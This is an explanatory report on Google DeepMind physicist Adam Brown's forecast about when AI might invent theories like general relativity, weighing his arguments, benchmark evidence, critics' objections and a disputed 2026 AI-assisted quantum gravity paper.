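# Adam Brown on when AI will contribute to frontier theoretical physics

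## What Brown predicted, and what he left undated

Adam Brown is a theoretical physicist who leads Blueshift, Google DeepMind's science and reasoning team. He has suggested that the last thing AI systems learn to do may be to invent general relativity from the physics that came before it, "perhaps in 10 years". He said this in an interview with Dwarkesh Patel, *Adam Brown — Bubble universes, space elevators, & AdS/CFT*, which the Dwarkesh Podcast released on 26 December 2024.

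The ten years in Brown's forecast run from December 2024. People often date the forecast to 2025, probably because Patel released the key passage as a separate video, *How Far Are We From An AI Einstein?* (2025), on 1 January, and Brown took up the same theme in a Stanford colloquium, *Artificial General Intelligence and the Future of Physics*, on 29 April.

### Brown's two careers

Brown studied physics and philosophy at Oxford, earned a doctorate at Columbia and held posts in the physics departments at Princeton and Stanford, according to the Aspen Center for Physics' *Adam Brown*. He taught general relativity at Stanford. He joined Google in 2018 and is a core contributor to Gemini, the company's main family of AI models. He says he has written around 40 papers in theoretical physics, according to *Training Sand to Think*, Video Highlight's summary of a public lecture he gave in June 2026.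 Rankless' *Adam R. Brown*, which draws on the publication database OpenAlex, lists 37. His co-authors include Leonard Susskind, one of the founders of string theory.

Brown knows the physics, and he also has a stake in the answer, because when he predicts what AI will do in physics, he is predicting the success of his own team's work. He told Patel that writing physics papers one by one was a "retail" trade, whereas in AI he was trying to contribute to the "wholesale production of knowledge". He thought that even a few days' worth of impact in AI could outweigh all the physics papers he ever wrote.

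Brown said this kind of attachment affected judgement in his old field, where theoretical physicists tend to be in love with their own theories. Before the Large Hadron Collider, the giant particle accelerator at CERN, switched on, many of them predicted with great confidence that it would find their own favourite particle. It found the Higgs boson, which physicists expected, and none of the more fanciful candidates. The same caution applies to Brown's forecasts about his own AI systems, even if he also knows them better than most of his critics do.

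### Models, physicists and gravity

Brown was referring to large language models, the technology behind Gemini and ChatGPT. A large language model (a "model" from here on) is a neural network, a huge web of numerical connections that nobody programs line by line. At first its output is gibberish. Engineers then train it on vast amounts of text. At each step the network predicts the next word, and the training procedure adjusts the connections to make the right word a little more likely. A second round of training, which the Video Highlight summary of Brown's lecture likens to finishing school, teaches the model to answer questions and solve problems.

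Theoretical physicists write down mathematical laws that might describe nature, work out what follows from them, and check that the results agree with each other and with experiment. The work is very specialised. Brown estimated that between 100 and 300 people work in high-energy theory, the branch that deals with the most basic particles and forces. He therefore felt that a physics paper he did not write might go unwritten for years, while in computer science somebody else would soon have the same idea.

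General relativity, which Einstein completed in 1915, replaced Isaac Newton's account of gravity. Newton treated gravity as a force that acts instantly across empty space, so if the sun moved, its pull on the earth would change with no delay. That conflicts with Einstein's 1905 theory of special relativity, in which nothing travels faster than light. In a second interview with Patel, the Dwarkesh Podcast's *Adam Brown* (10 July 2026), Brown explained how Einstein got past the conflict by taking an old coincidence seriously.

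A feather and a brick dropped in a vacuum chamber land at the same time. Gravity pulls harder on the brick, but the brick also resists acceleration more, and the two effects cancel exactly. Newton's law of gravity gives the force on an object of mass m as F = GMm/r², where M is the mass of the earth, r the distance to its centre and G a constant of nature. His second law is F = ma, where a is the acceleration. Equating the two forces cancels m and leaves a = GM/r² for both objects. This works only because the mass that resists acceleration equals the mass that gravity pulls on, and Newton's physics doesn't explain why the two are equal. Physicists call this equality the equivalence principle, and experiments had confirmed it to one part in a billion by Einstein's time.

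Einstein noticed that another familiar push has the same property. Passengers in a car rounding a bend feel thrown outwards in proportion to their mass, because their bodies tend to carry on in a straight line. In 1907 he asked whether gravity might be a push of that sort. If it is, the falling brick is moving in a straight line and the person sitting in a chair is not, which seems absurd unless space and time are curved. He took eight more years to finish the theory, in which gravity is the curvature of space and time rather than a force. The same equations cover the orbit of Mercury and the expansion of the universe. Brown told the Dwarkesh Podcast that one person, with a little help, got there from very few experimental facts. He chose this episode, which looks unlike any other in physics, as his measure for AI.

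### What "contribute" can mean

The word "contribute" can refer to work of very different significance, and Brown's statements are clearer when the kinds are separated. *Research help* is AI searching the literature, explaining, checking or calculating for a physicist who directs the work. A *solved problem* is an AI's new answer to a question that people had already stated precisely. A *new theory* is a new concept or law, produced by AI, that changes how physicists describe nature. These labels are not Brown's, and this report uses them only to keep track of which kind of contribution he was discussing.

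One of Brown's own papers is an example of a solved problem, because it answered an existing question without changing the laws of physics. A black hole with the mass of the sun would take about 10⁵⁵ times the present age of the universe to leak all its energy, and that time grows with the cube of the mass. Other physicists had proposed lowering a scoop on a rope to just outside the black hole and hauling the energy up, so that the time would grow only in proportion to the mass. Brown found that the scheme fails because of limits on how strong a rope can be, and that the time still grows with the cube of the mass.

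Some new theories are much bigger advances than others, and general relativity is among the biggest. Brown also mentioned renormalization, where physicists in the 1970s came to understand theories that were already years old much better. Their work changed how people think about nature without replacing the equations. An AI that did something similar would have produced new theory, though a much smaller advance than Einstein's.

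### What models could do in 2024

Nearly all the current uses Brown described were help with research, with physicists using models as "more of an assistant rather than agent". He said the models had been "totally useless" three years earlier but now beat any other search tool at finding papers relevant to an idea. Professors were also using them as private tutors on parts of physics they had never learned or had forgotten. Brown thought a model's answer was probably better than what a physicist would get by phoning any but the very best colleague.

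His example was squeezed light, a quantum state of light that physicists use at LIGO, the laser observatory that detects ripples in space and time called gravitational waves. While trying to explain the technique to somebody, Brown discovered that he did not understand it. He asked a model, and its answer identified exactly where his reasoning went wrong. This impressed him, but he said there must be at least a thousand papers on squeezed light at LIGO, and that models were typically not that strong on topics with only a handful of papers. Patel asked whether one of the thousand might already have corrected the same misunderstanding. Brown did not know, but he suspected that the model could have found the error without such a paper, since models also find bugs in code that nobody has written before.

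Brown described no research problems that the models had solved. He said they mostly handled "undergraduate-level material", although they had lately begun to get nearly everything right on an old graduate exam of his. These questions all had known answers, and he said one could certainly find research problems that the models could not solve. The models were improving quickly. In the abstract for his Stanford talk four months later, he described models leaping "from preschooler to undergraduate and beyond". He kept the sentence for *Artificial General Intelligence and the Future of Physics* (2026), his June talk at the Perimeter Institute in Canada, but changed "undergraduate" to "graduate student".

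Patel asked whether Brown saw early signs of Einstein's kind of thinking in AI models, at any level of difficulty. Brown said he had seen nothing that looked like inventing general relativity, "or even a toy version of that", and that physicists made no progress by asking a model outright to quantize gravity.

### "Perhaps in 10 years"

Brown's forecast answers a narrower question than people usually assume. Patel described how Einstein started from thought experiments and apparent contradictions and arrived at a unified theory, then asked how far AI was from doing the same. Brown replied with an order of events and later gave a date.

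Brown had "heard it said", and "kind of" agreed, that inventing general relativity from the physics of about 1900 might be the last thing models learn to do. He called it "probably the terminal step", after which there would not be much left for humans to do. This claim includes no date, but it does imply an order. If general relativity comes last, every smaller piece of original physics comes earlier, including the first solved problem and any more modest new theory.

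Brown gave a date after a digression on how fast AI was improving. He said it was "not totally clear" how many years the general relativity step would take, then remarked in passing that once AI can do this, "perhaps in 10 years", it will have "fully encompassed human intelligence". The ten-year estimate applies only to the general relativity step. Ten years from the interview's release is about the end of 2034.

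Brown did not say how likely he thought this was. His "perhaps" could mean a 50% chance or a 10% chance, and he added the condition "if it can do that". He was willing to give a probability on another question earlier in the conversation. When Patel pressed him on whether our universe began as a bubble inside a larger one, he said 50%, rounding down a little out of humility. Nobody pressed him for a figure on AI. His quoted words may also not be exact, because the published transcript is machine-generated, carries a warning about errors, and apparently renders "general relativity" as "generative relativity" in this discussion.

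Brown also did not say what would count as success. Today's models were trained on textbooks that cover general relativity, so a model that derives the theory on request may only be repeating what was in them. A fair trial would need a model that knows nothing later than the starting point, and someone would have to decide how many hints to give it. Brown also described the starting point in two ways, first as the laws of physics as understood at the turn of the last century, and a moment later as "Newtonian physics". Special relativity did not exist in 1900, so a model starting there would have two theories to find. In July 2026 he told the Dwarkesh Podcast that general relativity needs little more than special relativity and the equivalence principle. A model that started with both would have much less to do.

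Brown gave no date for smaller contributions. Patel asked why models that had read so much were not already making simple discoveries by connecting facts from different fields. Brown agreed that one might expect a person who had read and retained as much to be stronger, but did not elaborate. He hoped that better models would invent better notations and ways of representing problems, which have often led to breakthroughs in physics, but he did not say when. When discussing an effort to feed the output of astronomical observatories into a neural network and see what patterns it finds, he said only that he was "very curious to see what happens".

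By Brown's account, AI was already contributing to physics in 2024, as research help, and the ten years mark the end of the sequence he described. The summary "AI will contribute to physics in ten years" therefore gets his view nearly backwards, because it puts the ten years at the beginning. It also changes his "perhaps" to "will". *Physics Professors Are Using AI Models as Physics Tutors*, a commentary in the newsletter The Algorithmic Bridge from the time of the interview, distorts his view in the other direction. It starts from his remark about tutoring, which was about AI explaining physics that people already knew, and goes on to claim that AI would soon be superhuman in physics and mathematics, a breakthrough it credits Brown with foreshadowing.

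An original result from an AI well before 2034 would refute the shorthand but not Brown's statement, because his ordering requires such results to come first. Evidence against his statement would be AI producing a theory on the scale of general relativity while people could still easily outdo it at lesser kinds of thinking. If 2034 passed with no such theory in sight, that would also count against his statement, although his "perhaps" leaves some room for argument.

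## Why Brown expects models to reach original physics

Brown's optimism rests on a short argument about what models do when they answer a question. He told the Dwarkesh Podcast in 2024 that they look, in some sense, like "just interpolators". To interpolate is to fill in between things already learned, as a pupil does who measures a plant on Monday and Wednesday and estimates its height on Tuesday. Critics often say this to dismiss the models. Brown drew a more hopeful conclusion, because "the level of abstraction at which they're interpolating" kept going up. As premises, the argument runs:

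1. Models interpolate, but at a rising level of abstraction.
2. Seen from a high enough level, the step from Newton's physics to general relativity is also interpolation.
3. Nothing suggests that the rise stops at human level.

If all of this is true, models will eventually be able to invent something like general relativity, and they will produce smaller pieces of original physics before then. Brown has plenty of test scores showing that models have improved. He relies on extrapolation to argue that they will pass human level, and he has no direct evidence for the claim about general relativity.

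### How far the level has risen

The lowest level of interpolation is guessing which word usually follows another, but a physics exam requires more. Brown said that in a typical problem, the student turns a description in words into a mathematical problem and then solves it. The first step involves noticing that an unfamiliar situation resembles a familiar one, and Brown was happy to call that either creativity or interpolation.

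Brown's main evidence is a series of tests that were once too hard for models and are now too easy. 机器之心's *Hinton盛赞，Gemini核心贡献者演讲* (2026), a Chinese technology site's AI-assisted summary of his June 2026 lecture at the Perimeter Institute, gives his figures. On MATH, a set of hard school mathematics problems, the best early model scored 6%, partly because models could not understand the questions. A computer science doctoral student not especially good at mathematics scored about 40%, and a three-time gold medallist at the International Mathematical Olympiad scored 90%. Forecasters thought even 50% by 2025 was wildly optimistic. A system called Minerva passed 50% almost immediately, Brown's team reached 90% in mid-2024, and six months later ordinary commercial models solved nearly every problem.

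Models improved similarly on GPQA, a test aimed at first-year doctoral students in the sciences. Human experts average about 70%. Models at first scored close to random guessing, overtook the experts during 2024 and 2025, and now get nearly full marks.

Both tests are public, so a model might have seen the answers during training. To check this, Brown's team wrote new questions of the same kind that had never been on the internet. The models' scores barely fell, so they were probably not just recalling answers. They may still have been reusing methods they had seen many times, but that is what one would expect from Brown's first premise.

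Brown also tested models on the unpublished final exam from his graduate course in general relativity at Stanford. In December 2024 he said that models had scored zero three years earlier, had performed like a weak student one year earlier, and now got nearly everything right. According to the Chinese summary of his lecture, models took a year and a half to reach full marks on his relativity and quantum mechanics exams, perhaps counting from when they first scored above zero. Brown set and marked the relativity exam himself, nobody else can check the results, and he admitted that the exam might be easy for a graduate course. Full marks also show only that a model can use general relativity, which is much easier than inventing it.

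A stronger check of the same kind comes from Suvrat Raju, a theoretical physicist in Bengaluru, and his colleagues, who asked other physicists for unpublished findings that would each take a leading expert about a day to work out. Kagan-Kans reports in *I spoke to seven physics experts grappling with the AI revolution* (2026) that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra answered 49 of the 50 problems correctly, counting those where the physicists accepted its corrections to their own answers. Brown was not involved in these problems, and they come from real research, but people still chose and stated each one.

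The olympiad is the best-known of his examples. Its problems are new each year and need an idea as well as technique. A Turing Award winner had told Brown that language models would never solve them. In July 2025 a version of Gemini solved five of the six problems, enough for a gold medal. Anthropic's *Vibe physics* also records this result. Gemini wrote its solutions in ordinary mathematical prose, and according to the Chinese summary, the olympiad's president said the markers found them clear, precise and mostly easy to follow.

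Brown's lecture also included an example of a model failing a riddle. In the original, a father dies in a car crash and his son is taken to hospital, where the surgeon says, "I can't operate, he's my son." The answer is that the surgeon is the boy's mother. Brown reversed the riddle so that the mother died, and stated explicitly that the surgeon was the boy's father. The model missed the change and still answered that the surgeon was the boy's mother. The original had appeared thousands of times in its training data, and Brown attributed the mistake to a quirk of how models learn.

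The riddle complicates his first premise. A model can combine ideas in a new olympiad problem and still rely on surface resemblance when a question looks like something very common in its training data, so the level of abstraction does not rise evenly. This matters for original physics because a physicist often has to give up the familiar answer. By 1907, for example, Newton's account of gravity had been the standard answer for more than two centuries.

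### Was general relativity interpolation?

Brown's second premise is very hard to test. He said that inventing general relativity is presumably "just interpolation at some sufficiently grandiose level of abstraction", but he did not say what level he meant. After any discovery, somebody can describe it abstractly enough to make it look like a combination of earlier ideas. A model that invented such a theory would seem to confirm the premise, but if models kept failing, Brown could say that they had not yet reached the required level of abstraction. Since no result could show the premise false, it is not evidence that models will succeed.

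A narrower version can be tested against history: that all the ingredients of general relativity were already available, and Einstein only had to combine them. Brown's second interview with Patel, in July 2026, gives a good deal of support for this. The law of electric force had the same flaw as Newton's law of gravity, since it too seemed to act instantly, and physicists already had the cure. The two laws look almost identical:

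- gravity: F = −Gm₁m₂/r²
- electricity: F = +kq₁q₂/r²

Here q₁ and q₂ are electric charges, which take the place of the masses, and k is a constant like G. The electric law is exact only when the charges are at rest. James Clerk Maxwell's theory of electromagnetism adds magnetic forces between moving charges, and with those included, nothing travels faster than light. The obvious interpolation is to add similar forces between moving masses to the law of gravity.

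The comparison between gravity and the electric force fails because of a minus sign. Two positive charges repel each other while two masses attract, so the same mathematics applied to gravity would imply that the earth and the sun push each other apart. Einstein found a better comparison in the outward push that passengers feel on a bend, but it required accepting that people had been wrong about which paths are straight.

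The ideas Einstein needed already existed, but the closest analogy led to the wrong answer, and the right answer looked absurd. He had to choose which ideas to combine and which old belief to drop. Brown himself said that picking out this one clue from everything else was part of Einstein's "central genius".

Brown suggested that models could replace that judgement with a search. One could run many copies, tell each to treat a different fact as important and abandon a different assumption, and see how far each one got. With so few facts to start from, he said, there would be "only a finite number of things to explore". This argument is separate from the one about interpolation and more practical, since no single copy needs Einstein's taste, though the search still requires some way of recognising the right theory. Brown also thought that general relativity was a very lucky case, and that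 in other parts of science the possibilities branch much faster unless experiments narrow them down.

Tom Zahavy, also at Google DeepMind, rejects the second premise. *LLMs can't jump* (Zahavy, 2026) divides reasoning into three kinds: deduction applies a known rule to a case, induction generalises a rule from many cases, and abduction invents an explanation for a surprising fact. Zahavy accepts that a model given Einstein's starting assumptions could plausibly deduce the rest, but argues that it could never have arrived at the assumptions. It could not have deduced them, because the deduction starts from them. It could not have reached them by induction either, because almost no data disagreed with Newton. The one known anomaly was a small drift in Mercury's orbit, which astronomers blamed on an undiscovered planet. Einstein made the jump to these assumptions by imagining physical situations,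 and Zahavy concludes that models trained on language are "structurally incapable" of that jump without some internal simulation of the physical world.

Brown was talking about interpolating between ideas, and there were plenty of those. The lack of data is a good argument against a different claim, that Einstein fitted a curve to measurements. Zahavy's claim does have the advantage that it could be refuted, if a model trained only on text proposed new physical principles that turned out to be right. No model had done this when Brown gave his first interview.

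### Past human level

To show that the rise could continue, Brown turned in his Perimeter lecture to chess. He showed a graph of the strength of chess computers over time, which climbs steadily through the human level without slowing down. He divided the history into four stages, according to 机器之心:

- **Toy:** it was remarkable that a computer could find a sensible move at all.
- **Tool:** computers helped with particular jobs, such as calculating endgames or storing openings.
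- **Partnership:** a grandmaster working with a computer could beat any human or computer playing alone. Brown called these pairs centaurs.
- **Superhuman:** the best thing a grandmaster can do with a computer is let it choose the moves.

Brown expects science to go through much the same stages. A chess program that plays at the same level as a human makes up for poorer judgement by examining far more positions. Brown sees a similar pattern in today's models, which are better at applying known techniques than at deciding which direction is worth pursuing, although he said they were catching up quickly. Chess computers went on to surpass the world champion, and he sees no physical or logical reason why they should have stopped at human level.

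Chess and fundamental physics differ in how a program can learn whether it has done well. Chess has fixed rules and a clear result, so a program can play itself millions of times and learn from every win and loss, without any human games to copy. Its results also measure its strength. On the usual rating scale, a player rated 400 points above an opponent should score about ten points for every one the opponent gets. In fundamental physics, researchers are trying to find the rules, and no clear result shows whether a calculation has succeeded. Hugging Face's *physics-intern*, which describes an AI agent for theoretical physics, notes that experiments usually come later, if at all, and that the arguments are rarely formal enough for the software that checks mathematical proofs.

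According to Video Highlight, Brown acknowledged that mathematics and physics offer far more possibilities than chess. This difference weakens the comparison most for new theories. Solving a precisely stated problem is much closer to chess, because there is often a way to check the answer and a model can practise on thousands of similar problems. The comparison therefore makes it plausible that models will become superhuman at solving stated problems, but it provides much less evidence about whether they will invent new laws.

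Brown's other reason for expecting the rise to continue is the scaling laws. In 2020, researchers with a background in physics found that a model gets better at predicting text in a very regular way as its computing power, data and size grow together. The improvement is a straight line on a graph with logarithmic axes, and later work extended it over eight orders of magnitude. But the line measures only text prediction, not scientific discovery, and because the axes are logarithmic, each further step along it requires several times the computing power, data and model size of the last.

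Brown said that there was plenty of money left to spend on training, since a leading run cost a few hundred million dollars and the American economy produces almost $30 trillion a year. He said that this spending had been growing about 2.7-fold a year. If a run costs $300 million in mid-2026 and that growth continues, a single run will cost about $1.4 trillion by the end of 2034, when his ten-year period ends. That much growth looks unlikely, so much of the improvement would have to come from better methods, which Brown considers the more important source of progress.

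So his third premise holds up reasonably well if it means only that there is no barrier at exactly the human level. *Advice for a (young) investigator in the first and last days*, a talk at CBMM, MIT's centre for research on brains and machines, showed that up to 2023 models had passed human performance on one new test after another, faster each time. But progress could still slow for other reasons, such as cost or a lack of problems with checkable answers, and nobody knows whether that would happen before or after models could do what Einstein did.

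### LeCun's objection

Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, thinks language models are the wrong technology for human-like intelligence, however much they improve. LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, debated this with Brown in *Deep Thoughts of Artificial Minds*, which the New York arts and science centre Pioneer Works published in December 2025.

LeCun's case, as The Decoder reported it, begins with how the models work. Predicting the next word is manageable because a dictionary is finite, so a model can give each word a probability. The physical world is continuous, and nobody can list everything that might happen next in a video. Attempts to predict video pixel by pixel had failed for 20 years. LeCun wants systems that learn a simplified, abstract picture of a situation and make their predictions within it.

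He also compared models with children. A large model trains on roughly 30 trillion words or pieces of words, about 10¹⁴ bytes, which would take a person half a million years to read. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours. TeamDay's *Do LLMs Understand?*, a summary of the debate, gives the optic nerve's data rate as 2 megabytes a second. If that is right, the child has taken in about the same number of bytes through the eyes. The child understands that objects fall and that they still exist when out of sight, but no robot can yet clear a dinner table and fill the dishwasher.

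Brown replied that the amount of training matters less than the ability it produces. A cat learns to walk in a week and a human baby takes a year, but nobody concludes that the cat is more intelligent. He pointed to the olympiad problems, which were not in the training data, and to research that found circuits inside a model that carry out mathematical calculations. Nobody programmed these circuits, which formed as the model learned to predict text. He compared this to evolution, where a simple rule about leaving more offspring produced very complicated animals. According to *Do LLMs Understand?*, Thoughtful Technologist's notes on the debate, Brown also saw no sign that progress was levelling off, whereas LeCun thought it was.

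LeCun has not changed his mind. In April 2026 he told an audience at Brown University that language models were "completely helpless when it comes to the physical world" (The Brown Daily Herald, *AI pioneer Yann LeCun discusses new frontiers in the field at Brown*, 2026). He may be right, but that may not count for much against Adam Brown's forecast. Theoretical physicists work mostly with words and equations, and a system that cannot do physical tasks such as loading a dishwasher may still be very good at both. The olympiad result and the research-level mathematics of 2026 suggest this. LeCun's objection carries more weight for general relativity if Zahavy is right that Einstein depended on a physical sense of what falling feels like.

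### Who asks the questions?

Matthew Ginsberg, another Google DeepMind researcher, raised a different doubt at an American Physical Society meeting in Denver in March 2026. He was speaking in a personal capacity, right after the Harvard physicist Matthew Schwartz. Chua described the exchange in *Is ‘vibe physics’ the future?* (2026).

Schwartz predicted that language models would surpass human intelligence within five years, and said that physicists who used AI could give the world "10,000 Einsteins a century" instead of one. He measured intelligence by the number of adjustable connections in a model, which he said was growing about tenfold every year. Brown's lecture gives a much slower rate, with the largest models going from about a billion connections to a few trillion in ten years, or little more than a doubling each year. The number of connections is also a poor measure of intelligence,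 since Brown attributes more of the progress to better training methods than to size.

Ginsberg answered that asking questions is the essence of good physics and remains "100% our domain". He added that models give the consensus answer to a hard question, while the best physicists give an answer that goes against the consensus.

Brown has since offered a counterexample to the part about consensus. An OpenAI model disproved a well-known conjecture about distances between points, and Brown told Patel in July 2026 that mathematicians had probably failed to do so because they believed it was true. He said that models have "extreme patience" and will spend time on approaches that a person would consider a waste. But the model was answering a question that the mathematician Paul Erdős had posed in 1946, so Ginsberg's point about who asks the questions still holds. Ginsberg and Schwartz each said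 during the same session in Denver that AI might learn to ask good questions within the next decade.

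## How anyone would know that an AI's theory is right

Even if a model found the right question and the right theory, somebody would still have to recognise that the theory was right. In the 2024 Dwarkesh Podcast interview, Patel suggested running a thousand copies of a model, giving each a few random facts about the universe, letting them think for a year and keeping the most productive line of thought. Brown said this might work, but that judging the results would be "the tricky bit".

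Running many copies helps most when answers are easy to check. Brown compared such problems to those that computer scientists call NP, where a computer can check a solution quickly however hard it was to find. Splitting a very large number into its factors is hard, for example, but anyone can check a proposed answer by multiplying. Brown's own example was a new sorting algorithm that its inventor claims is the fastest yet. To test the claim, he said, "you can just run it and see". A reliable procedure for checking whether a proposed answer is right is a *verifier*.

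Brown said that physics has no good verifier. If a computer came up with special relativity, it could check that the theory was mathematically consistent, but somebody would have to do an experiment to confirm that moving clocks run slow. Human physicists have the same difficulty. Professors at prestigious universities disagree about which ideas are worth exploring, and the evidence can take a very long time to settle the matter.

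### Epicycles and beauty

Patel asked whether a model could test its theory against the enormous amount of existing astronomical data. Brown replied that a better fit to the data is only one reason why one theory replaces another. Astronomers who put the earth at the centre of the universe had the planets move on epicycles, small circles whose centres travel round larger ones. When Copernicus put the sun at the centre, he kept the epicycles, because nobody yet knew that orbits are ellipses. By Brown's account, the new system fitted the observations no better than the old one.

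A computer programmed only to match the data would have had no reason to switch, because it could have improved the fit of either system by adding more circles. Brown thought that physicists prefer revolutionary theories partly because they are more beautiful, and he concluded that someone would have to "teach these LLMs beauty".

A program could measure part of what he means by counting the adjustable numbers in a theory. Each epicycle adds several, such as its size and speed, so this count would favour ellipses. But it would not have favoured Einstein over Newton, because both theories of gravity contain the constant G and, once the speed of light is known, neither needs another. Brown also called beauty a reliable guide in the history of science, which seems too generous. Many physicists liked supersymmetry, a proposed partnership between known particles and heavier ones, partly because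 they thought it elegant, but the Large Hadron Collider failed to confirm it.

### Searching through the options

On the Dwarkesh Podcast in July 2026, Brown partly answered his own problem, drawing on the parallel search described earlier. One copy of a model might, for example, start from the equivalence principle and abandon simultaneity, the idea that everyone agrees on whether two distant events happen at the same time. Nobody would need to measure the gravitational constant G first, since general relativity works with any value of it.

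The search would then have two ways of rejecting theories without an experiment. A theory must be mathematically consistent, and it must agree with older theories wherever those are known to work, as general relativity agrees with Newton when gravity is weak and objects move slowly. Brown said these tests are enough only if very few theories pass them. If the number of consistent theories is unlimited, nobody will find the right one by thought alone.

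To use invented numbers, suppose that 10 yes-or-no choices define a theory, which gives 2¹⁰ = 1,024 candidates, and that a wrong theory has a one in ten chance of passing each of three independent checks. About one wrong theory will then survive alongside the right one, and a single experiment might decide between them. With 40 choices there are about 10¹² candidates, and the same three checks leave about 10⁹. It would take nine more checks of the same strength to reduce that to about one. More computing power would let the models examine candidates faster, but it wouldn't provide the extra checks.

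String theorists have bet that there is only one consistent theory of gravity that includes quantum mechanics, and that they can find it with very little help from experiment. Brown said that condensed matter physicists, who study materials such as solids and liquids, often have to do an experiment to find out which theory is correct. Those experiments are usually possible, whereas a direct test of quantum gravity is not.

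Such a test would need roughly 10¹⁵ times the energy of the Large Hadron Collider. Quantum effects in gravity should become strong at an energy of about √(ħc⁵/G), where ħ is the constant that sets the scale of quantum effects and c is the speed of light. This comes to 1.2 × 10¹⁹ gigaelectronvolts (GeV), while the Large Hadron Collider reaches about 1.4 × 10⁴ GeV with a ring 27 kilometres round. If the ring had to grow in proportion to the energy, it would be more than 2,000 light years round, which is why Brown spoke of "galactic-sized" colliders.

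### Einstein's wrong prediction

Even Einstein went wrong when he had only principles to work with. Before he finished general relativity, he used the equivalence principle to calculate how much the sun bends starlight. For light that just grazes the sun, his argument gives an angle of 2GM/(c²R), where M is the sun's mass and R its radius. That is about 0.87 arcseconds (an arcsecond is 1/3,600 of a degree), the same angle that Newton's physics gives for a particle moving at the speed of light. The finished theory gives twice that angle, about 1.75 arcseconds, because Einstein's early argument included gravity's effect on time but left out the curvature of space.

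Astronomers could look for the effect only during a total eclipse, when the moon blocks the sun's glare. Bad weather and the outbreak of the First World War each spoiled an early attempt. Brown thinks this was lucky for Einstein, who corrected his prediction before anyone could show it was wrong. Arthur Eddington's British expedition measured the bending in 1919, and its results favoured the larger value. According to Brown, this was when general relativity became the consensus.

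The early prediction would have passed both of Brown's checks, because it came from a true principle and agreed with Newton. A model that stopped there would have been wrong by a factor of two, and no known data on starlight would have revealed the error. But Einstein found his mistake by completing the theory, without any measurement of starlight, so the episode also supports Brown's view that thought alone can sometimes reach the right answer.

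Existing data did provide one good test, since general relativity accounts exactly for the drift in Mercury's orbit that Newton's theory could not explain. Brown finds this less satisfying than the eclipse result because he is more impressed when a theory gives the right answer before anyone has measured it.

### "LLM, please quantize gravity for me"

Two years after Brown said that this request gets physicists nowhere, a physicist used a model to work on the problem, though not by making that request. On 25 November, Venkatesa Chandrasekaran of Stanford posted *An algebraic quantization of gravity from the null cone* (2026), an 83-page paper proposing a quantum theory of gravity and crediting GPT-6 Astra with help. Chandrasekaran also works on OpenAI's reasoning team, according to *GPT-6 Astra Helped Write a Quantum Gravity Theory* (Faisal, 2026).

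Physicists usually combine general relativity with quantum mechanics by treating gravity as small ripples on a fixed background of space and time. The calculations then produce infinities that physicists cannot fully remove. Chandrasekaran starts instead from the region containing every place that a signal could visit on its way from one event to a later one. Two cones of light rays form its boundary. The equations that restrict the gravitational field can be solved exactly on these cones, which leaves a set of quantities that one can choose freely.

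He then replaces these quantities with operators, the mathematical objects that represent measurable quantities in quantum mechanics. To describe a larger part of the universe, he joins neighbouring regions by summing over every possible state of the boundary between them. He doesn't assume a fixed background, so space and time can fluctuate.

Chandrasekaran reports several checks on the theory:

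- **Gravitons:** he calculates the probability amplitude, the number from which a probability follows, for a pair of gravitons (particles of gravity) to appear and disappear on a light cone. The answer is finite, although the usual method of approximation gives infinity.
- **Black holes:** he recovers the standard formula for a black hole's entropy, s = A/(4Għ) in suitable units, where A is its surface area. For large black holes he also finds a correction of (106/45) log s, which agrees with an earlier result that Ashoke Sen obtained by a different method.
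- **Einstein's equations:** he derives them, with the first quantum corrections, as the low-energy limit of the theory.

These results would be impressive if the derivations are right, but physicists already knew the black hole formula, Sen's correction and Einstein's equations, so deriving them is more like explaining Mercury's orbit than predicting the eclipse result. The theory also covers only space without matter, and Faisal notes that the paper contains no experimental test.

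It is hard to tell how much of the work the model did. In his acknowledgements, Chandrasekaran writes that he developed "several of the calculations and proofs" in "back and forth collaboration" with GPT-6 Astra over many months. The work used about 400 million tokens, the pieces of words that models read and write, and OpenAI supplied the computing power. He does not specify which steps came from the model, and he is the only author. He had already published on closely related mathematics, including the behaviour of gravity on surfaces made of light rays, so the general approach was probably his. The model seems to have assisted with his research, though it may have contributed some important ideas.

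### The critics

The next day Jonathan Oppenheim, a physicist at University College London, argued in *Has AI come for quantum gravity?* (2026) that the paper "doesn't even come close to establishing a quantum theory of gravity". Oppenheim has a stake in the question too, because he works on a rival theory in which space and time are not quantum. But his objections are specific enough for others to check.

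His general complaint is about converting a classical theory into a quantum one. Multiplying two quantities in a different order can change the answer in quantum mechanics but not in classical physics, so one classical theory can lead to several different quantum theories. Oppenheim thinks the classical part of Chandrasekaran's calculation looks sound. However, the equations on the light cones can be solved in more than one way, and he expects the quantum theory to depend on which way Chandrasekaran chose. Every such choice adds branches to the search that Brown described.

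Oppenheim also proposes three quick tests for any theory of quantum gravity, and he argues that this one has not passed any of them:

- **Does it give the right black hole entropy by counting microstates?** These are the hidden arrangements that entropy measures. Oppenheim says that Chandrasekaran uses an older, indirect argument instead. It relies on a proof that a region of space and time has only a finite number of independent states, and Oppenheim says this proof assumes what it sets out to show.
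- **Is it independent of coordinates?** In general relativity, the physics does not depend on how anyone labels points in space and time. Oppenheim says that Chandrasekaran adopts this as an axiom without showing that any theory satisfies his axioms.
- **Does it reduce to general relativity?** Oppenheim says the derivation uses an operator for the energy that Chandrasekaran never constructs.

The objection about axioms is not quite fair, because Chandrasekaran argues in his last appendix that his theory satisfies them. But part of that argument relies on the number of states being finite, so it fails if Oppenheim is right that the proof is circular. Specialists could settle this without an experiment, because it is a question about mathematics.

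Oppenheim also used AI. He asked a group of agents running Claude, Anthropic's model, to list the known obstacles to this kind of theory and check whether the paper overcomes them. They listed 21 and judged that Chandrasekaran had solved one minor obstacle, avoided seven, assumed away six and not mentioned the other seven. Oppenheim was confident in the overall conclusion but had not checked every detail. The list is therefore useful for deciding where to look for mistakes, but it does not prove that the theory fails.

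*AI辅助提出量子引力新框架引争议* (张, 2026), in China's Science and Technology Daily, reported other reactions, which were mixed. Peter Woit, a mathematician at Columbia, saw no substantial progress. The astrophysicist Hontas Farmer said that some of the ideas overlapped with earlier work and that the paper made no new testable prediction. Nirmalya Kajuri, a theoretical physicist and science writer, thought that the paper made some progress but did not solve the problem, and that a similar paper might have attracted much less attention before the rise of AI.

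Closely related work had appeared four months earlier. In *Quantization of Gravity on Null Hypersurfaces*, Ciambelli and Klinger (2026) also constructed a quantum description of gravity on two intersecting surfaces made of light rays. They treated each surface separately and then joined the two at the corner where they meet.

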